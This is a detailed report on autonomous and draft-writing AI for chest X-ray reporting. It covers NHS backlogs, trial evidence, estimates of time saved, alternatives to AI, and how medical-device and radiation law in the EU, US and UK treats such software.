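In 2024, 976,000 examinations in England, 2% of the total, took more than a month to report, up from almost 750,000 in 2023, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, citing NHS data. CT and MRI scans accounted for 434,000 of them. The other 542,000 were simpler examinations, including X-rays of every part of the body. These yearly totals can't be compared with the 330,000, which was the number of X-rays waiting at one time.

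Most chest X-rays requested by general practitioners are reported much sooner. Woznitza and colleagues give a median reporting time of two days for England in April 2025, while patients waited a median of 15 days for a chest CT. In their LungIMPACT trial, a quarter of X-rays took more than about four days to report when AI did not set the reporting order.

National averages can hide severe local shortages. The shortfall of consultant radiologists ranges from 16% in south-east Scotland to 50% in the north of Scotland, and averages 43% in small acute hospitals, so the case for autonomous reporting is much stronger in some places than in others.

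### Does a faster report help the patient?

In the census, 79% of the doctors who lead radiology departments knew of patients whose condition had worsened because staff shortages caused delays, though the question covered all of radiology, not only chest X-rays. The college cites research in which each month's delay in cancer treatment raised the risk of death by about 10% in some settings. A month's wait for a report can therefore be dangerous, but saving a few hours may make no difference.

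In the LungIMPACT trial, AI prioritisation brought the median report forward by 13 hours but did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Patients also waited about as long for an urgent referral (14 days with prioritisation, 15 without) and for treatment (76 days with, 73 without), and their cancers were at similar stages. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting" but everything that follows, such as the CT appointment and the clinic slot. England's lung cancer pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the whole trial took place that quickly.

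An earlier trial sped up both the report and the follow-up CT scan. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomised sessions at a London hospital so that specially trained radiographers reported each X-ray either before the patient left or within 24 hours. Patients in the immediate group whose X-ray looked suspicious were offered a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in the immediate group and 63 days in the other group.

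Reports were hardly any faster in the immediate group, with a median time of under an hour versus one hour in the other, so the month gained probably came from the same-day scans. The trial had only 49 patients with lung cancer, all at one hospital, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result fits with LungIMPACT, which sped up only the report.

LungIMPACT tested changing the order of the queue, which doesn't remove any work from it, so the trial is not a direct test of autonomous reporting. Still, autonomous reporting would help most cancer patients in much the same way, by letting a radiologist reach their abnormal X-rays sooner. Reaching them sooner is unlikely to lead to earlier diagnosis in hospitals like those in the trial, unless radiologists use the saved time to report CT scans or the hospital speeds up the next steps.

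The trial does not rule out other benefits. Healthy patients could have their results in minutes instead of days, which would spare them some worry. Doctors might be able to act on faster reports in emergency departments and wards, which the trial did not include, and in hospitals where X-rays wait for weeks.

### How much time would it save?

Suppose a group of hospitals takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and the software clears 20% of them, about the share in the silent trial by Storey and colleagues. If a radiologist would have spent one to two minutes on each of those 20,000 X-rays, the software saves about 330 to 670 hours a year.

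A full-time consultant in Britain works about 42 hours a week, or 1,764 hours a year over 42 working weeks, which allows for leave. The saving is therefore 19% to 38% of one post. But consultants spend only 48% of their time on reporting, or about 850 hours a year, so a hospital would need to hire 0.4 to 0.8 of a consultant to gain the same reporting time.

The saving depends on the share of X-rays the software clears. The table keeps the assumption of one to two minutes each.

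| Share of X-rays cleared | Where the share comes from | Hours saved per 100,000 X-rays | Consultants needed for the same reporting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | ChestLink in four Danish hospitals | 130–260 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 15% | Lunit's software in two Dutch hospitals | 250–500 | 0.3–0.6 |
| 20% | Annalise at five NHS sites | 330–670 | 0.4–0.8 |
| 40% | Top of Oxipit's claimed range | 670–1,330 | 0.8–1.6 |

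Oxipit claims a range of 15% to 40%. The lower end is plausible, but the upper end is about twice what software set to cautious thresholds has achieved in most hospital studies. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, the software reached 36% only at the default threshold, where it missed 28 urgent findings.

The Dutch 15% is also a better measure of workload than the 19% given earlier for the same test, because its total includes the bedside, children's and incomplete X-rays that a radiologist would still have to read. But the researchers warn that the real saving may be smaller, since radiologists read normal X-rays faster than abnormal ones.

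The time saved depends on how long each X-ray takes to read, which varies a great deal. Clearing 20,000 X-rays would save about 1,330 hours at four minutes each, the upper end of Leiden's figure for all its chest X-rays. It would save about 73 hours at 13 seconds each, the average unaided reading time for X-rays without AI findings in the study of 18,680.

England takes 7 million chest X-rays a year. If AI reported 20% of them autonomously, saving one to two minutes each, it would free the reporting time of 28 to 55 consultants. That is at most 2.4% of the UK's shortfall of 2,313. Radiographers already report some of these X-rays, so radiologists would save even less time.

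A small saving can nevertheless stop a backlog from growing, but a little extra staff time may do the same. If 400 X-rays arrive each working day and the staff can report 390, the backlog grows by 2,500 a year. Software that cleared 80 a day would shrink the backlog. A radiologist could stop its growth by reporting ten more X-rays a day, which would take perhaps 20 minutes.

If between 0.15% and 0.25% of the cleared X-rays had a serious finding that a radiologist would have reported, as the Birmingham study and Storey and colleagues found, clearing 20,000 a year would add 30 to 50 serious misses, or one for every 7 to 22 hours saved. For a net benefit, the hospital would have to use those hours to prevent more harm than the miss causes.

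### What else could a hospital do?

Reporting radiographers are the best-tested alternative for chest X-rays. In the London trial, radiographers and radiologists separately reported 8,258 X-rays and disagreed on 1,361. Thoracic radiologists reviewed the reports of those 1,361 X-rays without knowing who had written them, and judged 62% of the radiographers' reports and 61% of the radiologists' reports to be accurate. The trial involved only three radiographers, so its results may not apply to all radiographers. Radiographers are also in short supply, and hospitals have to train them to report. But using them reduces radiologists' workload while a person still looks at every image.

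Outsourcing is quicker to arrange. The NHS spent £241 million on it in 2025, and the college expects £454 million by 2030 if the trend continues. Among heads of department, 86% worry about the quality of outsourced reports and 90% about the extra work, such as rechecking them. Outsourcing doesn't add many radiologists, since about three in ten NHS consultants also work part-time for remote reporting companies. Still, a health board in North Wales, where the shortfall is among the worst, credits outsourcing with cutting waits for scans and results, according to The News International's *UK cancer patients ‘deteriorating’ due to staff shortages, radiologists warn*.

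Using AI to put suspicious X-rays first saves no reading time, and LungIMPACT's investigators advise against it for X-rays requested by British general practitioners. It makes more sense where X-rays wait weeks to be read, because moving up the queue could save a patient far more than 13 hours.

Drafts could save about as much time as autonomous reporting. Northwestern's radiologists worked about 15% faster with drafts, and the saving applied to every X-ray that had one, whereas reporting a fifth of X-rays autonomously saves less than a fifth of the reading time. The benefit of drafts depends on radiologists still looking carefully at the images. In the census, 24% of heads of department who used AI to draft reports said it had reduced their workload, the highest share for any use of AI. But only 11% of departments use AI this way, and the college lists drafting among administrative tasks,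 so some of these tools may tidy up dictation instead of interpreting the image.

Some of the most effective measures don't involve AI. Among heads of department who had added administrative support or given more tasks to other staff, 70% said productivity rose, compared with 28% of those who had introduced AI. Consultants now spend about 6.4 hours a week on meetings with other specialists about patients, up from four in 2015. In a hospital group with 30 consultants, cutting this time by 16 to 32 minutes a week per consultant would save as much time as clearing 20,000 X-rays.

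Dinerstein thinks hospitals should first ask why doctors order so many X-rays. The college also believes that too many scans don't help patients, and recommends software that helps doctors choose the right test. But UK guidance encourages doctors to use chest X-rays more, because there is some evidence that this finds lung cancer earlier and improves survival.

Training more radiologists would do most for the shortage, but it takes nearly six years on average. There are plenty of candidates, with about 11 applicants for each first-year training post. Economic modelling for the college suggests that 10% more training places would close half the shortfall and save £100 million after ten years, if productivity also rose by 1.9% a year. Hospitals could act sooner by ending recruitment freezes, which affected 38% of departments in 2025, twice the share of the year before. Stephen Harden, the college's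 current president, calls for this in *We spend millions on NHS outsourcing while cancer patients are stuck waiting*. He points out that the £362 million the NHS spent on outsourcing, overtime and temporary staff would pay for more than 3,000 consultants. Money alone wouldn't produce that many trained people, but the comparison suggests that the shortage results partly from how the NHS spends its budget.

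Autonomous reporting isn't available immediately in Britain either, because the law would have to change first. Several of these alternatives are already in use.

### The cost argument from New York

Some hospital managers want to use AI to employ fewer radiologists rather than to make up for a shortage. In 2026, the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed it. Semafor reports that he expected major cost savings and said AI is now better than people at spotting breast cancer.

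The American College of Radiology and RSNA had already told the FDA that they objected to autonomous AI on safety grounds. According to the foreword to the British census, radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures, teach, and oversee AI. A hospital that replaced their reporting would still need someone to do this other work.

Skill at finding breast cancer is also weak evidence that software can safely clear chest X-rays. The savings from clearing them would be modest. The census figures imply that a consultant costs about £119,000 a year. At that rate, clearing 20,000 X-rays would save between £23,000 and £94,000 a year, depending on whether the hospital counts all of a consultant's hours or only those spent reporting. American salaries would give a different figure. The hospital would have to pay for the software and for checks on its results out of the savings.

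The cost argument also conflicts with the shortage argument. If radiologists use the saved hours to report CT scans, patients benefit but the wage bill stays the same. If the hospital cuts posts instead, it saves money but the queues don't get shorter.

### When the alternative is no report

Autonomous reporting looks most attractive where no radiologist would ever read the X-ray. A system that misses too many abnormalities to replace a radiologist might still be well worth using if the alternative is no reading at all.

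But software that only clears normal studies is of little use to a clinic with no radiologist. In the invented hospital with 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them abnormal, the system at its 0.10 threshold cleared 283 and passed on 717. If a clinic had the same X-rays and nobody to read those 717, 280 healthy patients and 3 with an abnormality would get normal reports, and the other 297 with an abnormality would get no report. The clinic needs either a radiologist who reads its images remotely or software that can also describe disease, which is a harder task and outside ChestLink's certification.

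The case for autonomous reporting is much stronger when a radiologist is available but can't read everything. Suppose a remote radiologist has time for 700 of the 1,000 X-rays. If the clinic sends 700 at random, the radiologist reads about 210 of the 300 abnormal ones, and 90 go unread. If the software first removes the 283 it considers normal, the radiologist can read nearly all the rest, including about 290 abnormal X-rays, which leaves about ten abnormal ones unread.

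The clinic would get the same improvement by using the software only to put likely normal X-rays last, because the radiologist would read the same 700 images. The only difference is that the 283 patients at the end of the queue would receive no report instead of an AI report. An AI report is better than none for the 280 who are healthy, but it could harm the other three if they ignored their symptoms because of it.

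Whether the shortage justifies autonomous reporting depends a lot on who else looks at the X-ray. In many clinics, the doctor or nurse treating the patient will examine it, with or without a formal report. In those clinics, the fair comparison is between the software and that person, who may have little training in reading chest X-rays but can see how ill the patient is. The main studies of systems that clear normal X-rays compared the software with radiologists, so they don't show whether it would miss less than the treating doctor or nurse. They also don't show whether the doctor or nurse would still look at the X-ray after the software had called it normal.

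## How do regulators classify autonomous and assistive imaging AI?

A clinic can only buy software for autonomous reporting if the manufacturer may lawfully sell it for that use. Regulators sort medical software into risk classes, and software in a higher class undergoes more checks before sale. The class depends on the use the manufacturer declares, called the intended purpose, and on the harm a wrong output could cause in that use.

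A company selling a neural network that scores chest X-rays would need separate evidence to sell it for moving suspicious X-rays up the queue, marking possible nodules for a radiologist, or reporting normal studies without a radiologist, even though the code might be identical. DeepHealth, an imaging software company, uses one model in its chest X-ray products in Europe and the United States. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the US clearance covers software that marks four groups of findings, including nodules and consolidation. The clearance would not allow DeepHealth to sell the same model to write reports.

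Under EU law, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, including a hospital, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The Dutch researchers could test Lunit's detection software for clearing normal X-rays because they used old images and no patient's care depended on the result. A hospital that did the same with live cases would have to get the software certified for that use.

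### Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. The European Commission describes its four classes as low risk (Class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Rule 11 assigns software to a class:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in Class IIa.
- It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
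- It moves to Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors the body has its own rule, and everything else is Class I.

The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that this leaves virtually no medical software in Class I.

If the 66-year-old smoker's nodule is cancer, a false normal report could delay his treatment until it is too late. Read literally, Rule 11 puts any software that could cause this in Class III. ChestLink is in Class IIb, so Oxipit and the organisation that certified it must have judged the likely harm to be less severe. That view has some merit, since a patient whose symptoms persist can return to the doctor, but the rule covers decisions that *may* cause death, which clearly includes missing a lung cancer.

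Classification under Rule 11 does not depend on whether a doctor checks the output. Like an autonomous report, a draft provides information for a diagnosis, and if it omits a nodule and the radiologist signs it unchanged, the harm is the same.

### What a CE mark proves

Manufacturers certify Class I devices themselves. For the higher classes they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

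The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management and examines its technical documents, including the clinical evidence. Under EU guidance, a software manufacturer has to show that the output relates to a real medical condition, that the software calculates the output reliably, and that the software works in its intended patients and setting. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The manufacturer then declares that the device complies with the law and adds the CE mark.

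A CE mark on imaging AI means that a notified body accepted the manufacturer's evidence for the stated purpose. The regulation sets no maximum miss rate, so the mark doesn't show that the software misses fewer abnormalities than a radiologist. Hospitals usually can't inspect the evidence themselves because the technical documents are confidential.

If ChestLink had been placed in Class III, Oxipit would normally have had to carry out a clinical investigation, which is a study in patients, and publish a summary of the device's safety and clinical performance. Neither is generally required for Class IIb software, so a hospital considering ChestLink has to rely on published studies, whatever Oxipit chooses to share, and its own tests.

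The certificate may not make it clear that the software is autonomous. According to Oxipit, ChestLink's certificate describes a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". That phrase doesn't mention normal studies or the absence of a radiologist. A buyer would have to look for both in the intended purpose, which appears in the instructions for use.

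### Different degrees of autonomy in one class

In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI, an American company, announced that the notified body Scarlet had certified a2z-Drafter in Class IIb under the MDR. The software helps radiologists report CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. It detects 182 findings and gives each one a priority, and the hospital's reporting system can then turn the findings into draft text. A physician reviews the whole scan and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

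ChestLink and a2z-Drafter are both Class IIb, although only ChestLink can close a case without a radiologist. A hospital therefore can't determine from the class whether a radiologist must read the image.

EU guidance on Rule 11 may explain why autonomous and assistive products can fall into the same class. It uses a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that tries to harmonise device rules. The grid classifies software by how serious the patient's situation is and what the software contributes.

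| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

"Driving" clinical management includes helping with a diagnosis and sorting patients by urgency, which is what a2z-Drafter does. Because it looks for emergencies such as bleeding around the brain, the "critical" row applies and the result is class IIb. An autonomous normal report is closer to a diagnosis, and it is also class IIb if a typical patient's situation counts as serious but not critical. This reasoning is an inference from the companies' product descriptions, and they may have argued their cases differently.

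The class also depends heavily on which row of the grid is chosen. ChestLink's place in Class IIb is easy to defend in primary care, where most patients are not in immediate danger, but harder in an emergency department, where a missed collapsed lung could kill someone within hours. If the intended purpose includes such patients, the grid points to Class III.

### Vara's certificate for breast screening

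Mammography offers an even closer comparison, because one company's products cover several degrees of autonomy. In June 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a Class IIb certificate for software that analyses tomosynthesis (3D mammograms). It describes its products as approved to read alongside a radiologist or as an independent reader. In September, Vara announced another Class IIb certificate, for "autonomous triage". The AI can report screening mammograms that it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. Although Vara calls this triage, it is autonomous reporting, because the cleared studies leave the queue.

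Vara says the certification was possible only because of a monitoring system called ATMON. The system sets the operating threshold at each site, tracks equipment changes and daily performance, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these signals move outside set limits.

Public evidence for autonomous use is limited. Vara points to PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women in the German screening programme. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, in which radiologists still read the images. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, but they chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The notified body, which Vara has not named, may have seen other data on autonomous use.

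The certificate is a limited precedent for chest X-rays. It covers only organised screening of women without symptoms, and Vara estimates that about 97% of mammograms in such screening are normal. Doctors usually order chest X-rays because something seems wrong, and nearly half of those in the NHS trial by Storey and colleagues were abnormal. Vara's software also looks for only one disease, whereas a normal chest X-ray report rules out visible signs of many.

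### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Medical AI counts as high-risk if its device class requires assessment by a notified body, so ChestLink, a2z-Drafter and Vara's products are all high-risk. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system.

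None of this applies to medical devices yet. EU lawmakers used the "Omnibus" amendments to the Act to postpone the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) explains. The AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

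Once the EU AI Act's duties apply, it will be hard to decide what human oversight means when nobody looks at the image. A radiologist who signs drafts can override each output, but Article 14 mentions automation bias, which suggests that a signature alone may not be enough. For autonomous reports, oversight would have to cover the whole service, through audits and the power to switch the software off.

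Vara argues that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight the Act will require. That may be right, but much of ATMON's work is automatic, and automatic monitoring counts as human oversight only if a person watches the signals and can act on them. No court has decided whether oversight of the service is enough.

Oxipit's case study on Leiden University Medical Centre cites the AI Act as one reason for having a physician validate each result. Article 14 only weakly supports this. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, it requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for medical images, though lawmakers evidently could have written one. Leiden's legal obstacle is probably mainly Dutch law, since countries have their own rules on who may evaluate an X-ray.

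### Plans to change the European rules

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed an MDR revision that would rewrite Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, a Commission official said the aim was to match a device's class more closely to its clinical risk and to the IMDRF's grid.

Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects some software to move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software will stay in Class IIa or above. The disagreement probably matters little for products that report X-rays or draft reports on them, because both help to diagnose serious diseases and are therefore unlikely to be in Class I.

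The wording of the new rule could matter more. In *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, COCIR, which represents makers of imaging equipment, objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. A company with a drafting tool would have good reason to argue that the tool only informs the radiologist, who makes the diagnosis. A regulator could reply that the tool drives the diagnosis because the radiologist starts from a finished report. If the new rule separated these cases clearly, a device's risk class might finally give some indication of its autonomy.

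Other parts of the proposal would reduce outside checks on devices already in use. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes audits every two years and ongoing reviews instead of a fixed five-year certificate. After the first year, manufacturers of Class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of annually. Manufacturers would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. Less frequent checks are a bigger concern for autonomous reporting than for drafts, because a radiologist who reads every image may notice that the software has become less accurate.

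The proposal would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The BioMed Alliance (2026), a group of European medical societies, says this must not reduce the requirements. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in those checks, but the concern is reasonable for software that works without a radiologist.

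The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove overlaps between the AI Act and the MDR and have the Commission write tailored rules for medical AI, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* on the Romanian news site Calea Europeană. It also wants rules for health institutions on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. Parliament planned a full vote for its 14 to 17 December session, after which it can negotiate with the member states. The current Rule 11 stays in force until Parliament and the member states agree.

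The MDR also lets a health institution make and use its own device without a CE mark if the device meets the basic safety requirements and no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients as well. A hospital could in principle build its own drafting model this way, but this becomes harder to justify as more certified products become available.

### The American categories

The FDA's Classes I, II and III don't correspond to the European classes of the same number. The FDA also sorts imaging AI by function into four categories. All four are Class II, and the category is more informative to a buyer than the class.

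| FDA category | What the software does | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Alerts staff to a study that may be urgent | Reads every study in the queue |
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Interprets the image and the marks |
| Diagnosis | Assesses whether a lesion looks suspicious for cancer | Makes the diagnosis |
| Detection and diagnosis | Finds abnormalities and describes them | Reviews the whole image |

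DeepHealth's US clearance falls in the detection category. Under the regulation for that category, the software is not meant to replace a radiologist's review.

None of the four covers software that finalizes a case on its own or software that writes a complete report. A drafting tool does more than mark or describe particular findings, because it also states what is absent. For example, "The lungs are clear" is a conclusion about everything the software looked for.

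A radiologist's signature doesn't exempt a drafting tool from regulation. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from its medical device rules, but not software that analyses medical images. A program that only tidies up a radiologist's dictation, without processing the image, may fall outside those rules.

### Routes to the American market

Most imaging AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If Oxipit named a detection aid as the predicate for ChestLink, the comparison would fail on intended use. The aid's safety depends on a radiologist reading every image, and ChestLink removes that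 radiologist for the studies it reports as normal.

A device without a suitable predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low to moderate. The manufacturer has to show that general rules and specific conditions, such as particular tests or labelling, can make the device reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and later products can use that device as a predicate. Riskier devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

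In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous system, through De Novo, as The Next Web recounts. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in primary care, and no clinician interprets the result. The FDA therefore doesn't treat autonomy alone as a reason for refusal. But IDx-DR looks for one disease in people known to have diabetes, whereas the maker of an autonomous chest X-ray system would have to show that the system can exclude many diseases in patients with many different symptoms.

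Changes after authorisation can also need review. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA explained how manufacturers can get planned changes to AI software approved in advance. For example, a manufacturer that wanted to adjust the operating threshold at each hospital could define the permitted range and the tests in its original application.

### Breakthrough designations for drafting tools

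Two companies have announced that the FDA granted their drafting tools Breakthrough Device Designation. The programme is for devices that could treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly disabling conditions more effectively. A device must also meet a second criterion, such as using breakthrough technology or offering significant advantages over existing options. The manufacturer gets more contact with FDA staff during development and priority review when it applies for authorisation.

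The FDA grants designation on a reasonable expectation of benefit, before it has judged whether the device is safe and effective. The manufacturer still has to complete one of the ordinary regulatory routes before it can sell the product.

In June 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and generates preliminary report text, had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation. Harrison.ai announced the same designation in November for software that drafts a report from the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history. A radiologist edits and approves the draft. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the device is for investigational use only and that the FDA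 has not cleared or approved it.

Harrison.ai also reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. That is about three times the saving at Northwestern, where radiologists used drafts in routine work, so it needs confirmation outside a pilot. In another internal test, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 important findings. Such a benefit would justify using drafts, but the figure doesn't show how many false findings they contained or how many of the correct ones a radiologist would have accepted.

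According to the same announcement, only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the other 84% are probably still in development rather than rejected by the FDA. Still, a hospital shouldn't plan its staffing around a product just because it has the designation.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Their classification rules are older than Rule 11 and put more software in the lowest class. Manufacturers can use the British UKCA mark, but the government also accepts CE marks. In 2023 it extended that acceptance, until June 2030 for devices certified under the MDR. Northern Ireland applies the MDR.

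A manufacturer with a European certificate can register its product with the MHRA and sell it in Britain without a second full assessment. But as Nash and colleagues read British radiation rules, a human must still sign the report, so a hospital could not use a registered product for autonomous reporting. Drafts signed by a radiologist meet this requirement.

The table lists what a manufacturer needs in each place to sell the two kinds of software, with the products discussed above.

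| | Autonomous reports of normal studies | Drafts for sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| **EU: what it needs** | CE mark with a notified body's certificate, Class IIb so far. AI Act oversight duties from August 2028 unless lawmakers change them | The same |
| **EU: what has been authorised** | ChestLink for chest X-rays, Vara for breast screening | a2z-Drafter for CT |
| **US: what it needs** | De Novo or premarket approval for the first of its kind, 510(k) if a suitable predicate exists | Probably De Novo for the first of its kind, 510(k) if a suitable predicate exists |
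| **US: what has been authorised** | IDx-DR for diabetic eye disease | Aidoc and Harrison.ai have announced Breakthrough designations, which do not permit sale. a2z-Drafter is not FDA-cleared |
| **Great Britain: what it needs** | UKCA mark or accepted CE mark, and MHRA registration. A human must still sign the report | UKCA mark or accepted CE mark, and MHRA registration |
| **Great Britain: what has been authorised** | A CE mark such as ChestLink's can support sale but not unsigned reports | A CE mark such as a2z-Drafter's can support sale |

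## Is a report without a clinician's signature lawful, and must patients be told?

ChestLink's CE mark allows Oxipit to sell the software for autonomous reporting. Other laws, covering medical radiation, the practice of medicine and automated decisions about people, determine whether a hospital can use it without a person interpreting the X-rays. Britain's official guidance deals with autonomous software directly.

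### What British law requires

X-rays carry a small radiation risk, so British law regulates each step from the request to the result. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, or IR(ME)R, give duties to four parties. The employer, usually a hospital trust, writes the procedures. The referrer requests the X-ray and supplies the clinical information, the practitioner decides whether the benefit justifies the radiation, and operators do the practical work.

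Regulation 12(9) requires the employer to take steps to ensure that each patient's X-ray has a recorded "clinical evaluation". This is an interpretation of the image, "including the outcome and implications". For the smoker with weight loss, "no abnormality" is an outcome, and the advice to have a CT scan anyway is an implication.

Clinical evaluation is one of the operator's tasks. An operator can be "any person" who has adequate training and whom the employer has entitled to do the task. Operators are responsible for the tasks they carry out. Unlike referrers and practitioners, they don't have to belong to a regulated health profession, so the law doesn't require a radiologist to do the evaluation. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026) gives the example of an intensive care clinician who checks on a chest X-ray that a line is in the right place and writes the result in the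 patient's notes.

*The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* added software that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation" to the equipment that the rules cover. This description fits software that drafts reports for sign-off, but not software that replaces the operator. A hospital that uses drafting software must record the version in an inventory, test it before first use and at regular intervals, and set standards for its performance.

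### Is autonomous reporting really prohibited?

Nash and colleagues conclude that a report without a clinician's signature is unlawful, and official guidance supports them. The Department of Health and Social Care states in its *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* that software may support clinical evaluation "but cannot be used autonomously". The Royal College of Radiologists repeated this in August 2026. In *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, the NHS tells developers that only trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation.

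The Care Quality Commission, which enforces the regulations in England, takes a broadly similar position. Its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, includes the principle that AI can enhance human decision-making but not replace it. The principle applies to all health and social care and isn't a ruling on X-rays.

The regulations themselves don't mention a signature or autonomous software in their rules on clinical evaluation. A hospital could argue that regulation 12(9) requires an evaluation but doesn't specify who must make it. This argument is weak, because the regulations treat evaluation as a practical task that employers allocate to entitled "individuals", and software isn't an individual. But the department's guidance isn't binding, and only a court could settle the question.

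In *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025), Oxipit's chief executive, Peter Corscadden, suggests that the legal barrier to autonomous reporting may be "a misunderstanding, or a mirage". He accepts that IR(ME)R doesn't currently permit it "unless certain conditions are met", but thinks the concerns fade if a radiologist can sign the automatic report and the hospital has good quality assurance.

Whether he is right depends on what the radiologist does before signing. Signing is lawful if the radiologist has looked at the image and so evaluated it, but the report is then a draft for sign-off and the hospital saves much less time. A radiologist who signs without looking hasn't interpreted the image. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a signature as taking responsibility for a specific task, and says a duty holder who delegates a task must still have the work overseen, reviewed or checked. Signing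 a hundred reports at the end of the day without reading them is unlikely to meet that standard.

Corscadden also mentions sending the reports to a low-priority queue for later review, much like the outside checks on red dot's results. IR(ME)R sets no deadline for the evaluation, although the department recommends that it be timely, so a later check might satisfy regulation 12(9). The period before the check is harder to defend, because the Royal College of Radiologists counts any assessment of an image that affects the patient's care as a clinical evaluation, which an operator must carry out. If a doctor sends a patient home because of the AI's report before the check, the clinical evaluation has in effect been done by software instead of an operator.

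A more promising route, at least in emergency departments, is for the treating doctor to evaluate the image with the AI's report as an aid. Many of these doctors already evaluate images, and the hospital can train and entitle them as operators. This isn't autonomous reporting either, because a clinician still interprets the image. It also wouldn't suit most X-rays requested by general practitioners, who usually rely on the hospital's report.

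A hospital that ignored the rules could face enforcement under health and safety law. Hospitals that leave X-rays unreported can also be criticised, since the Royal College of Radiologists considers an X-ray unjustified if nobody evaluates it. Corscadden cites the college's 2024 survey, in which 33% of departments "auto-reported" some studies or didn't report them at all. An auto-report is usually a standard text that leaves the evaluation to the referring team. This is lawful only if someone on that team is entitled to evaluate the X-ray and records the evaluation.

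Northern Ireland has separate regulations and hasn't adopted the 2024 changes on software. It still requires an evaluation, and the college applies most of its guidance there too.

### Will the British rules change?

In September 2026, the medical device regulator, the MHRA, published 44 recommendations from an independent commission on healthcare AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve writes in *AI In Healthcare* (2026) that all 44 have since been accepted. The changes it describes concern how regulators approve and monitor devices. Allowing software alone to evaluate an X-ray would also require a change to IR(ME)R.

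Current government policy points towards using AI to assist radiologists. According to *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the government is spending £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029, as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists.

### Elsewhere in Europe

IR(ME)R implements part of an EU directive on radiation protection, 2013/59/Euratom, which still applies in EU countries. The directive makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of the outcome. The practitioner must be a doctor, a dentist or another health professional whom national law allows to take this role.

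The person responsible for an evaluation may not have to carry it out. One country could perhaps accept a named radiologist who takes responsibility for an autonomous service without reading each image, while another could require a person to interpret every X-ray. The directive allows for both positions, so ChestLink's certificate can be valid throughout the EU even if its autonomous use is lawful only in some countries.

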